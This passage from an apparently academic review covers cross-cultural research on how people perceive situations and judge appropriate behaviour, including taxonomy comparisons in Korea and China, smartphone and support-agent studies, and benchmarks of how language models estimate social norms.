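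Ethics rules restricted the questions in two countries. The Saudi survey had no items on kissing, and the Kuwaiti survey had none on kissing or flirting and left out two dilemmas about breaking religious rules and traditions. These gaps barely affect averages across 90 societies. But people are most likely to forbid a question where the norm is strictest, so the missing answers are probably furthest from the world average. A developer who filled the gaps with that average would probably make the model too permissive in countries where it should be careful.

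Societies' scores for individualistic morality are also not fully comparable. The nine dilemmas reflected a single underlying dimension everywhere, but some worked differently in different societies, so the scale doesn't have full measurement invariance. This makes the ranking of societies, and the estimated gap between Ethiopia and Sweden, less certain. The finding that situations matter more than societies doesn't depend on the scale.

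### Reasons instead of fixed rules

A specification could give the reason behind a rule, such as "don't suggest anything that the mourners would find disrespectful", instead of a fixed rule for each situation, such as "don't suggest singing at a funeral". The fixed rule is right in Athens but wrong in Tallinn. The reason applies in both cities, as long as the model has information about how mourners there feel about singing, which it can look up or ask for.

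The survey gives some support to this approach, since more and less individualistic societies agreed closely about which behaviours are vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. But that evidence comes from averages over dozens of societies. Worldwide, each situated behaviour received about 326 answers about concerns, or fewer than five per society, which is far too few to reveal a local exception like the Estonian funeral songs.

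Fixed rules would also work fairly well across societies, because the ratings were so similar. Reasons work better mainly when local custom differs or when nobody has written a rule for the case. Cases without a rule are common for AI models, because arguing and cursing are the only ones of the 15 behaviours that a text-based assistant often has to decide about. "Don't be inconsiderate" can still apply in such cases, for example when a model sends a surgeon twelve notifications during an operation.

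Developers can't work out from reasons alone how much weight each concern should get. A user might ask for a rude limerick for a wedding speech when the guests come from two countries, and people in one country mind vulgarity much more than people in the other. The developer has to decide whether the model should follow the taste of the user, the guests or the company.

The model must also work out whether a behaviour would be inconsiderate in the situation at hand, and situation characteristics could help with this. High Duty and Intellect suggest that people are trying to concentrate, and high Negativity suggests that a flippant remark could hurt. It is still unknown whether such scores predict what people find inconsiderate. Eriksson and colleagues did not score their situations on any taxonomy, and ten situations would be too few to test eight dimensions.

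## Whether the dimensions mean the same in different cultures

Rules that refer to situation characteristics can fail in three ways when applied in another country. Suppose a young man's uncle asks him for a loan, and people in two countries rate the situation and say what the nephew should do.

- The dimensions may differ. In one country, ratings of family obligations rise and fall with ratings of tasks and deadlines, so one Duty dimension covers both. In the other country they are unrelated, and Duty covers only work.
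- The readings may differ. Both countries mean the same thing by Duty, but people in one give the uncle's request a 6 and people in the other give it a 2.
- The rules may differ. Both countries give the request a 6, but people in one think the nephew has to pay, while people in the other think he can politely refuse.

It follows from the shared-meaning test that a developer can handle cultural differences in rules by writing local rules, but that this won't work if the dimensions themselves differ. Differences in how people read the same situation are an intermediate case, because the model needs local rules and also has to estimate how people in the user's country would see the situation.

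### Merging two taxonomies in South Korea

DIAMONDS and CAPTION both grew out of American lists, so their dimensions may not fit together in the same way elsewhere. Heejeong Moon and Hyunnie Ahn checked this in *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies*. In an online survey, 363 employed Koreans with college degrees, aged 25 to 39, each recalled what they had been doing at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. or 7 p.m. the day before and rated it on Korean translations of both scales.

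Moon and Ahn averaged the ratings of the statements in each dimension, which gave 15 scores per situation, and ran an exploratory factor analysis on the scores. They settled on seven groups, the same number Rauthmann and Sherman found in 2019 with Western participants. In the table, D stands for DIAMONDS and C for CAPTION.

| Group | Western participants | Korean participants |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | Negativity (D), Deception (D), Adversity (C) | Negativity (D), Deception (D), Adversity (C), Negative Valence (C) |
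| Threats | Mating (D), Adversity (D), Negative Valence (C) | Mating (D), Adversity (D) |
| Tasks | Duty (D), Importance (C) | Duty (D), Intellect (D) |
| Thinking ("resolution" in Korea) | Intellect (D), Complexity (C) | Importance (C), Complexity (C) |
| Positivity | pOsitivity (D), Positive Valence (C), humOr (C) | pOsitivity (D), Positive Valence (C), humOr (C) |
| Sociality | Sociality (D) | Sociality (D) |
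| Typicality | Typicality (C) | Typicality (C) |

Twelve of the fifteen dimensions stayed in the same groups. The new group, resolution, is about dealing with problems effectively and analytically. It is fragile because Complexity loaded almost equally on resolution (0.53) and tasks (0.51). A slightly different sample could have moved Complexity to tasks and left Importance in a group by itself.

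The other changes may have little to do with Korean culture. Moon and Ahn suggest that Intellect joined Duty because their participants did office work, where most duties require some thought. If so, American office workers might produce the same result. Moon and Ahn also suspect that Negative Valence moved because the Korean translations blurred the difference between CAPTION's two sets of negative adjectives.

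Mating was paired with Adversity in both the Korean and the Western participants' ratings. Moon and Ahn suggest that many young Koreans see dating and marriage as a financial threat, but that doesn't explain the Western result. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that many of the Mating statements ask about sex, which can be unwanted. With only three groups, Mating belonged with pleasant situations among the Western participants but not among the Koreans, which is a better sign of a cultural difference.

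The agreement on seven groups is also weaker than it looks. Researchers often keep only factors with an eigenvalue above one, which are those that account for more variation than a single original score. Only three factors met this threshold, and the seventh had an eigenvalue of 0.58. Moon and Ahn kept seven partly because the earlier study had done so. The evidence is stronger for the three broad groups of negativity, positivity and tasks.

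Because Moon and Ahn averaged the statements first, their factor analysis could not show whether the Duty statements belong together in Korean. Moon had tested this separately on the same participants, using confirmatory factor analysis. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90, DIAMONDS scored 0.92 and CAPTION 0.89. So the eight DIAMONDS dimensions seem to fit the Korean data acceptably.

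### Starting from Chinese idioms

A translated scale can show whether American dimensions apply in other cultures, but it can't reveal dimensions that the American list left out. *A taxonomy of situations from Chinese idioms* (Yang, Read and Miller, 2006) avoided this problem by starting from Chinese, which has many short idioms for kinds of situation, such as "frost on top of snow" for one misfortune after another. Chinese and American participants sorted idioms into groups, and their groupings largely agreed.

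This is encouraging, because a Chinese list could easily have contained kinds of situation that made no sense to Americans. Similarly, Oreg and colleagues' six Hebrew dimensions reappeared among Americans. But people can agree that two situations are alike without agreeing on why. A Chinese sorter might group two idioms because both involve a loss of face, while an American might group them because both are embarrassing.

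There is fair evidence that the broad dimensions carry over between cultures, and some evidence that the finer ones combine differently. No one has yet shown that culture, rather than occupation or translation, causes the differences.

### Everyday situations in 62 countries

The International Situations Project, which psychologists at the University of California, Riverside run with collaborators around the world, has produced the largest body of evidence on how people in different countries see their situations. *The World at 7:00* (Guillaume, Baranski and colleagues, 2016) reported the project's first large study, the 20-country survey in which participants, mostly students, used the RSQ to describe what they had been doing at seven o'clock the previous evening.

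The researchers averaged the sorts within each country and correlated the national averages, which gave a mean correlation of 0.84. The United States and Canada were the most alike (0.95), and South Korea and Denmark were the least alike (0.73). The typical evening was simple, sociable and mildly pleasant.

*Situational experience around the world* (Lee, Gardiner and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 15,318 people from universities in 62 countries, using 42 languages. Some participants in the first study had forgotten what they were doing at seven, so this time people could choose any situation they remembered well from the previous day. The mean correlation between countries was 0.81.

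National averages make people look more alike than they are. When Lee and colleagues compared individuals, two people from the same country had an average correlation of only 0.166, and two people from different countries 0.139. The figures fit together, because averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each person. If two countries are about equally varied, then roughly

correlation between national averages = correlation between people in different countries / correlation between people in the same country

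which gives 0.139 / 0.166 = 0.84, close to the actual 0.81. For a model that has to guess how one user sees a situation, the individual figures matter more. They suggest that the user's country would help only a little.

Uganda looked like an exception, since its average profile had a mean correlation of just 0.16 with those of other countries. Lee and colleagues could not explain this. They wondered whether the 93 Ugandans had understood the statements differently, although the Ugandans took the survey in English and their answers to other questionnaires looked normal. When individuals were compared, Ugandans had an average correlation of 0.23 with one another and 0.17 with people elsewhere. Allowing for how alike the Ugandans were, the formula gives 0.17 / √(0.23 × 0.166), or about 0.87. A mistake in the calculations therefore seems more likely than a difference in meaning, because 0.87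 is so far from 0.16.

### Which characteristics vary most

Both studies used a statistic called eta to measure how much the ratings of each statement varied between countries. Its square is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between countries. The table shows some statements that were among the 15 most or least variable in both studies.

| Statement (shortened) | Eta, 20 countries | Eta, 62 countries |
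|---|---|---|
| Being abused or victimised | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Potentially anxiety-inducing | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| A chance to show ambition | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| People have different roles or status | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Potentially enjoyable | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| A decision needs to be made | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Success requires cooperation | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Someone is trying to convince you | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Even the statement that varied most across countries in either study, that the situation could be emotionally arousing, had an eta of 0.32, so only about 10 per cent of its variation lay between countries. The rankings also differed between the studies, with enjoyment among the least variable characteristics in the first and among the most variable in the second.

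Guillaume and colleagues noticed that negative characteristics seemed to vary more between countries than positive ones. They suggested that countries may differ in the norms that regulate unpleasant situations. The pattern did not appear in the larger study, even when Lee and colleagues looked only at the original 20 countries.

The list of statements changed between the studies. The 89-statement version that Guillaume and colleagues used has nothing about religion, honour, shame or family. The newer version includes statements about all four, and "Religion is relevant in this situation" was among the three most variable statements (0.27). None of the eight DIAMONDS dimensions covers religion, so a DIAMONDS profile would leave out information that a model would need when helping to plan a lunch meeting during Ramadan.

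### Whether people read the same event differently

These surveys can't show whether people in different countries read the same situation differently, because every participant described a different event. In the first study, Danes reported less need for reassurance than Chinese participants did. Danes may spend their evenings with people who need less of it, or they may notice the need less. The problem of separating contact from construal therefore also arises when comparing countries.

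The high correlations don't show that the dimensions mean the same in different cultures either. On almost any ordinary evening people are allowed to talk and nobody is being abused, so statements like these make any two national profiles look similar. Guillaume and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that participants understood the statements in much the same way. It makes gross mistranslation unlikely, but if a single statement such as "a job needs to be done" had a different meaning in one language, the correlation across all 89 statements would hardly change.

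Moon and Ahn mention a more direct hint, from a 2016 study of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Cambodia. Only the Americans reported both positive and negative emotions in situations usually associated with fear. Moon and Ahn think this may reflect an American taste for excitement. But the participants seem to have described the situations themselves, so the Americans may have had different situations in mind, such as riding roller coasters rather than encountering snakes.

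People from different cultures may well interpret adverse situations differently. Sanchez found that fewer situation cues were associated with Adversity than with Sociality, and interpreted this as a sign that adverse situations are more ambiguous. Culture could have more influence on how people interpret ambiguous situations. This is only plausible for now, but researchers could test it by showing people in several countries the same videos and asking them to rate each one on the same taxonomy.

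### Whether equal scores mean equal amounts

Such a test would also need a scale with measurement invariance, which comes in degrees. Suppose that

x = τ + λf + e

where x is someone's rating of the statement "a job needs to be done" and f is how much Duty they perceive. The baseline τ is the rating they would give with no Duty at all, the loading λ is how much the rating rises with each point of Duty, and e is error.

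The weakest degree, configural invariance, requires only that the same statements belong to the same dimensions in each country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings (λ), and scalar invariance requires equal loadings and equal baselines (τ). If λ is 1 in two countries but τ is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, people who perceive three points of Duty will rate it 4 in the first country and 5 in the second. A rule that applies "when Duty is above 4.5" would then take effect only in the second country. The rule "be more formal as Duty rises" would still work in both, because it requires only metric invariance.

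Published tests of this kind for DIAMONDS or its rivals are hard to find, even with students and online volunteers, and none seem to have used representative national samples. The Korean figures of 0.92 and 0.89 come from one country, so they can't show whether a score of 5 in Seoul means the same as a 5 in Chicago.

*Measurement Invariance of Personal Well-Being Index (PWI-8) Across 26 Countries* tested a simpler scale, made up of eight questions about well-being, using answers from 5,731 university students. The scale had configural invariance but only partial metric and scalar invariance. The researchers concluded that it was suitable for studying what correlates with life satisfaction in each country, but not for comparing countries' raw scores. A 32-statement scale that covers eight dimensions would probably be no more invariant across countries.

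Some methodologists consider these standards too strict for comparing societies. They prefer to check whether a scale relates to other variables as theory predicts. By this looser standard, the RSQ has a mixed record. As individualism is usually understood, people in more individualistic countries should report more opportunities to express unusual ideas, but in Guillaume and colleagues' exploratory study they reported fewer (a correlation of −0.73 across 20 countries). However, the overall pattern of links between individualism and the RSQ's statements was moderately similar in the two studies (a correlation of 0.47).

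### When people agree about the situation but not about what to do

Funerals in Estonia and Greece are the best documented example of differing rules. Estonians and Greeks both considered a funeral one of the most constrained situations in the survey, but they disagreed sharply about singing at one.

The example isn't perfect, because Realo and colleagues calculated constraint from the appropriateness ratings themselves and didn't ask anyone how sad or sociable a funeral is. A Greek funeral might turn out to be higher in Negativity, so the readings might differ too. But such a difference seems unlikely to explain the disagreement about singing, which an established custom easily accounts for.

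Other evidence seems to count against differing rules. Guillaume and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of the United States and Japan that found remarkably similar behaviours associated with being criticised. Kuper and colleagues found that the links between dimensions and behaviour generalised well across countries. However, both studies concern what people did, and Kuper's team looked at broad kinds of behaviour, such as being playful or taking charge. People in two countries may both be subdued at funerals but disagree about whether singing there is acceptable.

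Differing rules are therefore the best supported of the three failures, especially since the survey of 90 societies also found different norms for the same named situations. The evidence for differing dimensions is limited to the finer groupings, and differing readings are only plausible. This is fairly good news for developers, because differing rules are the easiest of the three to fix.

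## Sensors and support agents: recognising a situation from its cues

A model can apply a rule for situations high in Duty or Negativity only if it can work out how much of either a situation involves. In nearly all of the research so far, people supplied these scores through questionnaires, but few users would keep using an assistant that asked for eight ratings before every answer. To pass the recognition test, the assistant has to infer the profile from cues. Before current language models were available, two research teams tried to automate this step, one using smartphone data and the other using facts about people's meetings and acquaintances.

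### Predicting ratings from smartphone data

*Snapshots of Daily Life* (Schoedel, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) followed 455 adults across Germany for two weeks in the summer of 2020. An app on each participant's Android phone asked about their current situation two to four times a day, with one yes-or-no question for each DIAMONDS dimension. This produced reports on 9,790 situations. The participants' average age was 41, so the study avoids the reliance on students that limits most diary research.

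The app also logged phone activity, including calls, app use, music, Bluetooth connections and movement, for half an hour before and after each report. From these logs the researchers extracted 1,356 cues. Some were simple, such as whether it was evening, and others took some inference. For example, the researchers assumed a participant's home was wherever the phone usually was between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. They dropped cues that were mostly missing, hardly varied or nearly duplicated another cue, which left 136.

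They then trained a separate statistical model for each dimension and tested it on participants left out of its training data. Simple linear models did about as well as more complex ones, so the table gives the linear results. The third column shows how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen situation in which the participant reported the dimension than to a randomly chosen one in which the participant did not. Guessing would do this half the time. The last column is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no predictions and the participants' answers.

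| Dimension | Situations that involved it | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 47.1% | 70.6% | 0.30 |
| Intellect | 26.8% | 64.4% | 0.18 |
| Sociality | 56.8% | 59.0% | 0.13 |
| Mating | 28.2% | 58.8% | 0.13 |
| pOsitivity | 72.8% | 56.0% | 0.07 |
| Negativity | 18.6% | 54.1% | 0.04 |
| Deception | 3.3% | 56.5% | 0.04 |
| Adversity | 4.6% | 52.2% | 0.02 |

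The models beat chance on the first five dimensions but not on the last three, by the researchers' strict standard of p < 0.001. Negativity, with a corrected p of 0.028, would have passed the more usual threshold of 0.05. Deception has a higher ranking score than pOsitivity, but there were so few deceptive situations that its score varied widely from one test to the next.

Even the successful models relied on rather crude cues, mostly time and place. Only 0.4 per cent of the situations classed as involving Duty fell on a weekend, compared with 46.0 per cent of those classed as free of Duty. The Intellect model classed no weekend situation as calling for deep thought. These models had mostly learned that people work on weekdays, so they would probably misjudge a nurse's Saturday shift or a student revising on a Sunday. Calls and messages contributed little to the Sociality model, which relied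 more on whether people were out. About 90 per cent of the situations it classed as unsocial took place at home, although people also socialise there, for example at family dinners. Germany still had social distancing rules at the time, which may have affected where people met.

Because the models shared the same few cues, their predictions for different dimensions were also more strongly correlated than participants' own answers. Answers about Duty and Mating were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.06), but the predictions for the two correlated at −0.74. For Duty and Intellect, the correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.82. Schoedel and colleagues attribute the overlap to real similarities between the dimensions, which is plausible for Duty and Intellect but can't explain the figure for Duty and Mating. An inferred profile can therefore do worse on the separation test than the taxonomy it is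 based on. For example, two colleagues who are attracted to each other and working late are in a situation with both duty and romance, but these models would seldom predict both.

### Why three dimensions were so hard to detect

Rarity may be one reason, since only about 320 of the situations involved Deception and 450 involved Adversity. The researchers gave these cases extra weight in training, but weighting doesn't add examples. Rarity doesn't explain Negativity well, though, because participants reported it about 1,800 times.

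The phone data also lacked the right cues. A log can show that somebody took a call at 3:10 p.m. without showing whether the caller was a friend or a debt collector, or what the two people said.

Another reason is that people disagree more about some dimensions than others. Most people associate a workplace with duty, but they differ on whether it is pleasant or threatening. Schoedel and colleagues cite earlier findings that people in a situation and outside raters agree more about Duty and Sociality than about Adversity and Deception. A model trained on many people's answers can learn only what those people have in common. Data about the individual may help. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, the models had each person's usual mood as a baseline, and adding phone data modestly improved predictions of negative feelings, though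 not reliably of positive ones. Feelings are not situation characteristics, but software that has a baseline for its user may also detect Negativity more easily.

Schoedel and colleagues warn against using their models to judge how one person sees one situation, which is what an assistant would need to do. Even a far better detector would raise many false alarms about rare characteristics. Suppose it caught 80 per cent of deceptive situations and wrongly flagged only 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 situations like those in the study, about 33 would involve deception. The detector would flag 26 of these and 97 of the others, so nearly four out of five alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if the model responded by asking who had sent the message, but not if it refused to help.

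### A three-level design for support agents

The second team started from what an assistant would do with a profile once it had one. Kola, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents*, proposed a design for software such as personal assistants and virtual coaches. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's general model of situation awareness, which has three levels:

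1. Perception. The agent collects cues from sensors and from the user, such as the setting, who arranged the meeting, and how well the user knows the other person.
2. Comprehension. It infers a DIAMONDS profile from those cues.
3. Projection. It uses the profile to predict how the user is likely to behave, and which of the user's personal values, such as health or independence, the situation will promote or harm.

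In their main example, a phone's sensors might produce the same data for dinner with a friend and dinner with a prospective employer, although the user will behave quite differently. The agent therefore asks about the user's regular contacts once, during setup, and later asks only for missing information. Once the agent knows the relationship, the dinner with the prospective employer should score higher on Duty.

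The agent offers help when it predicts behaviour the user would not want, or when a value the user cares about is at stake. It also explains itself and takes corrections. In another of the team's examples, the agent advises a user to skip a party because parties usually lead the user to smoke. The user replies that the venue is non-smoking, and the agent takes this into account in future. Kola and colleagues say it is still an open question how the agent should store such a correction.

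This design has the same weakness as a specification based on profiles. The cues include whether the other person ranks above the user, but DIAMONDS has no dimension for power. Since the third level works from the profile, rank can affect the prediction only indirectly, for instance by raising Duty. A developer could avoid this by passing a few cues, such as rank, directly to the third level.

### The scheduling agent

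Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2021), in *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents*, tested the design on the simple task of predicting how much priority a user would give to a meeting. An agent could use such predictions to advise someone whose meetings clash. The 278 participants each named five people they knew and answered questions about those relationships. They then read descriptions of eight hypothetical meetings with people on their list, such as a weekly meeting to get feedback on a project, for a total of 2,224 meetings. They rated each meeting's priority from 1 to 7 and scored the meeting from 1 to 6 on each of the eight DIAMONDS dimensions.

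The team compared how well a model could predict priority from three kinds of input. The figure for social cues comes from the team's earlier analysis of the same data.

| Input | Mean error in predicted priority (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| People's own DIAMONDS ratings | 0.98 |
| Social cues | 1.35 |
| DIAMONDS scores inferred from the social cues | 1.37 |

People's own ratings predicted priority clearly better than the cues did. This is the best evidence so far that a situation profile can be useful to an AI assistant, but the 0.98 is probably too high. The same person gave both the DIAMONDS ratings and the priority, which inflates the link between them, as it does in diary studies. Someone who already regards a meeting as important may rate it high in Duty for that reason. The two questions are also close in meaning, since people tend to prioritise meetings where "a job has to be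 done". A fairer test would predict one person's priorities from someone else's ratings of the same meetings.

The inferred scores did no better than the cues because they contained no new information. Suppose that h is the model that turns cues into a profile and g is the model that turns a profile into a priority. Then

predicted priority = g(profile) = g(h(cues))

A priority predicted from an inferred situation profile is still a function of the cues used to infer that profile. A model that predicts priority directly from the cues could in principle learn the same function, so using an intermediate profile can't beat the best possible direct model. The inferred profile also misses anything the cues leave out. For example, two participants might both consider a weekly dinner with a close friend, but one of them has just quarrelled with the friend. Their own ratings would reflect the quarrel,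 but their inferred profiles would be identical because the cues don't include it.

An intermediate step can still help in practice when training data are scarce, or when the software has learned elsewhere how cues relate to characteristics. It didn't help here, though the setup may have put it at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers trained g on people's own ratings and then applied g to inferred ones. The eight scores in the inferred profile still predicted almost as well as the dozen or so cues, and the difference between 1.35 and 1.37 was not statistically reliable. This gives developers a reason to use profiles as a summary that people can read and write rules about, even if profiles don't make predictions more accurate.

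The next table shows how well the cues predicted each dimension. It compares the best model with the simple baseline of guessing the dimension's mean every time.

| Dimension | Error when guessing the mean | Error of the model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mating | 1.03 | 0.85 | 17% |
| Duty | 1.55 | 1.34 | 14% |
| Intellect | 1.30 | 1.17 | 10% |
| Sociality | 1.13 | 1.02 | 10% |
| pOsitivity | 1.26 | 1.14 | 10% |
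| Negativity | 1.37 | 1.25 | 9% |
| Adversity | 1.36 | 1.29 | 5% |
| Deception | 1.09 | 1.04 | 5% |

The model reliably beat guessing on every dimension except Adversity and Deception. Its error for Deception is one of the smallest in the table, but the error from guessing is small too, presumably because most of the meetings involved little deception.

So neither study could reliably detect Adversity or Deception, the two dimensions that matter most for caution, although one used phone data from people's actual days and the other used hypothetical meetings. An assistant built on either system would probably have missed the landlord's dishonesty towards the tenant. For Negativity, the phone data were almost no help, while the social cues helped a little, perhaps because they included relationship quality.

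### When users want to hear about duty

An assistant also has to justify its advice, and situation characteristics might give it a natural way to do so. Kola and colleagues tested this with 290 people, who read about a fictional user called Alice who has time for only one of two meetings. Her agent recommends which one to attend. In one pair of meetings, she could either exchange updates with a colleague or help another colleague solve a problem, and the agent recommends helping. One explanation used a cue, saying that Alice is expected to give help in that meeting. Another used a characteristic, saying that the meeting involves more duty because someone is counting on her.

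In the first experiment, each of 100 participants saw only one kind of explanation. Among those who agreed with the agent's choice, about 70 per cent found the explanations satisfying, complete and convincing, whichever kind they saw. A control group disliked the irrelevant reasons it was shown, such as "because it is spring". Among people who would have picked the other meeting, 40 per cent found explanations citing the characteristic convincing, compared with 22 per cent for those citing the cue. This difference rests on a few dozen answers in each group, because only about a quarter of the answers came from people who disagreed.

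The other 190 participants saw both explanations side by side. The table shows which one they found more satisfying, depending on the dimension on which the two meetings differed.

| Dimension | Preferred the cue | No preference | Preferred the characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 36.2% | 7.2% | 56.6% |
| pOsitivity | 37.3% | 14.5% | 48.2% |
| Intellect | 43.4% | 20.5% | 36.1% |
| Negativity | 59.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% |

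People liked explanations based on duty but disliked those that mentioned stress. The results for pOsitivity and Intellect varied too much between pairs of meetings to support a conclusion. The result for Negativity may reflect tone more than the dimension itself. In the researchers' example, the cue-based explanation gave a reason to choose the recommended meeting (Alice has a better relationship with the person she would meet), while the explanation based on Negativity gave a reason to avoid the rejected one (it could be stressful). Kola and colleagues suspect that people dislike negative framing. The study used only two pairs of meetings for each dimension, so the choice of a few words could have determined the result.

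However, a model can use a score without mentioning it. Kola and colleagues warn that an agent could upset someone by wrongly announcing that a sensitive situation is high in Negativity. A specification could let the model use the inferred score to choose its advice, but have it mention the underlying cue when explaining that advice. In a three-level agent, this explanation would still be honest because the score was inferred from the cue.

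Participants also explained in their own words why they would choose a meeting, and in 12 per cent of cases the reason was about time, such as one meeting being more urgent or harder to reschedule. Neither DIAMONDS nor the list of cues includes urgency, which is a small but practical gap. In 43 per cent of the cases where people gave a cue or a characteristic as their own reason, they then preferred the agent's explanation of the other kind. Kola and colleagues suggest that some users want to hear a reason they hadn't thought of. But 43 per cent is close to what we would expect if people's own reasons were unrelated to the explanations they preferred, so a model probably can't use a person's reason to predict which kind of explanation they will prefer.

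### Language models as raters

Both systems worked from cues that researchers had defined in advance. The scheduling agent had no access to what people said to each other. The phone app only sorted typed words into categories and scored how positive or negative they were, so it couldn't recognise a threat or a lie in a message. Kola and colleagues planned to extract characteristics from written descriptions next. Language models have since made that easy, as *The Structure of Social Situations* showed by using them to code stories in bulk.

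In *Who We Are, Where We Are*, Soni, Nilsson and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-R1 score social media posts from 1 to 9 on each DIAMONDS dimension, using two worked examples per dimension. Predictions from these scores correlated at 0.53 with human annotators' ratings of the writer's well-being in each post, which is respectable for only eight scores per post. But other measures taken from the same people's writing, such as signs of depression or resilience, reached 0.63 alone and 0.62 with the DIAMONDS scores added. As with the scheduling agent, a profile inferred from the available information added nothing to a good direct reading of it. The data set was small, with 199 annotated posts from at most 30 people.

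This is only indirect evidence that the model scored the situations correctly. The annotators judged well-being from the same posts, so they and the model could agree about how a post sounds and both be wrong about the writer's day. Soni and colleagues did not compare the model's scores with the writers' own ratings of their situations.

Other research suggests that such a comparison would reveal a gap. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) compared GPT-4's interpretations of the emotions in texts with reports from each text's writer and from outside readers, and found that they were closer to the outside readers'. According to the University of Turku's *AI can evaluate social situations similar to humans*, ChatGPT's ratings of social features in pictures and videos were more consistent than a single person's, though the combined ratings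 of several people were more accurate. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but they still can't use information the writer left out. Language models seem good at estimating the situation effect, meaning how most people would see a situation, and weaker at estimating what is particular to one perceiver.

One remedy is to tell the model more about the perceiver. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) describes giving a model the writer's personality traits and prompting it to reconstruct how the writer perceived the event at the time. A chatbot rarely has a personality profile of its user, but it can ask a question, as Kola's agent does when a cue is missing.

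Developers would still need to know how accurate language models are on each dimension, and especially whether text makes Adversity and Deception easier to detect. Researchers could begin with the 64 written scenarios in *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of language models' decisions. Two psychology researchers independently rated each scenario on all eight dimensions and reassessed any ratings more than a point apart. Their ratings could serve as an answer key for how outsiders see a situation, but a key for how insiders see it would have to come from people rating their own conversations with an assistant.

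For Deception, the insider's rating may be the wrong target. Suppose a widower asks a chatbot how to wire £4,000 to a woman he met online, whose luggage is stuck at customs. He would probably rate the situation high in Mating and pOsitivity and zero in Deception. A model that reproduced his ratings perfectly would explain how to make the transfer, while most outside readers would suspect fraud. The smartphone study has the same problem, because a participant who had been successfully deceived would have answered "no" to the question about Deception. A specification could therefore have the model use the user's own view for dimensions such as pOsitivity, and a well-informed outsider's view for Deception and Adversity. This division would also suit what language models already seem to do best.

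## Benchmark tests: how AI models handle social situations

Reading a situation correctly is only part of behaving well in it. A model may recognise a funeral but misjudge what the mourners would mind, or judge that correctly and still write something tactless. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. In some studies they ask a model to estimate how appropriate people find a behaviour, and in others they change the situation and check whether the model's own behaviour changes.

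### Estimating what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the 555 situated behaviours in the 2023 American grid. The researchers described the rating task to each model and asked what rating average American raters would give. They asked five times per behaviour and averaged the answers. The models saw no sample ratings and were given only a phrase, such as "at a job interview", to describe the situation.

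GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, explained 89 per cent of the variance in the average ratings. GPT-5 explained 91 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 82 per cent. The researchers also compared how far each model's estimates were from the averages with how far each of the 555 raters' own ratings were.

| Model | Average error (0–9 scale) | Raters who were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
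| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Raters could give only whole numbers. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers too, the models still beat between 96.0 and 99.6 per cent of raters.

GPT-5 explained more variance than GPT-4.5 but had a larger average error. This is possible because raising every estimate by one point changes the average error but not the variance explained.

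To get these scores, the models must have captured much of how the setting changes what is acceptable. In this grid, the interaction between behaviours and situations is at least 0.65 times as large as the differences between behaviours, so each behaviour's average rating alone could explain at most 1/1.65, or about 61 per cent, of the variance.

### The largest errors

The next table shows six of the ten situated behaviours that GPT-4.5 misjudged most, with the other models' errors for comparison. A minus sign means the model's estimate was too low.

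| Situated behaviour | Average rating | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Running at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Kissing at the cinema | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the cinema | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
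| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |

Strimling and colleagues offer tentative explanations. People who rated reading in church probably thought of hymns and scripture, while three of the models may have treated it as reading a book during the service. Films and novels may make kissing at the cinema seem more welcome than it is to people sitting nearby. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but at the cinema it is the most considerate way to speak to a companion.

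Several of these mistakes may have occurred because the phrases are so short. "Run at a football game", for example, could describe a player or a spectator. A chatbot in a real conversation would often have enough context to tell which, so such errors may matter less in practice than in a benchmark.

### Why it is easy to beat the raters

The people and the models did different tasks, since each person gave their own opinion while the models estimated an average. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is partly true, but people still disagree, and a rater with unusual standards would score badly even if they knew exactly what everyone else thought.

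The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The median standard error of the average ratings was 0.32. With about 40 raters per item, the standard deviation of individual ratings is about 0.32 × √40, or 2.0. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the typical distance between one person's rating and the average is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 points. A person who knew every average perfectly but gave their own honest rating would be off by about 1.6 points, more than twice GPT-4.5's error. So this comparison can't establish that the model understands the norm better than the raters do.

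*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up on the same 555 situated behaviours, compared how accurately 320 people and six models estimated the average ratings. The models were still clearly more accurate than the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if they were judging each behaviour simply right or wrong rather than estimating an average.

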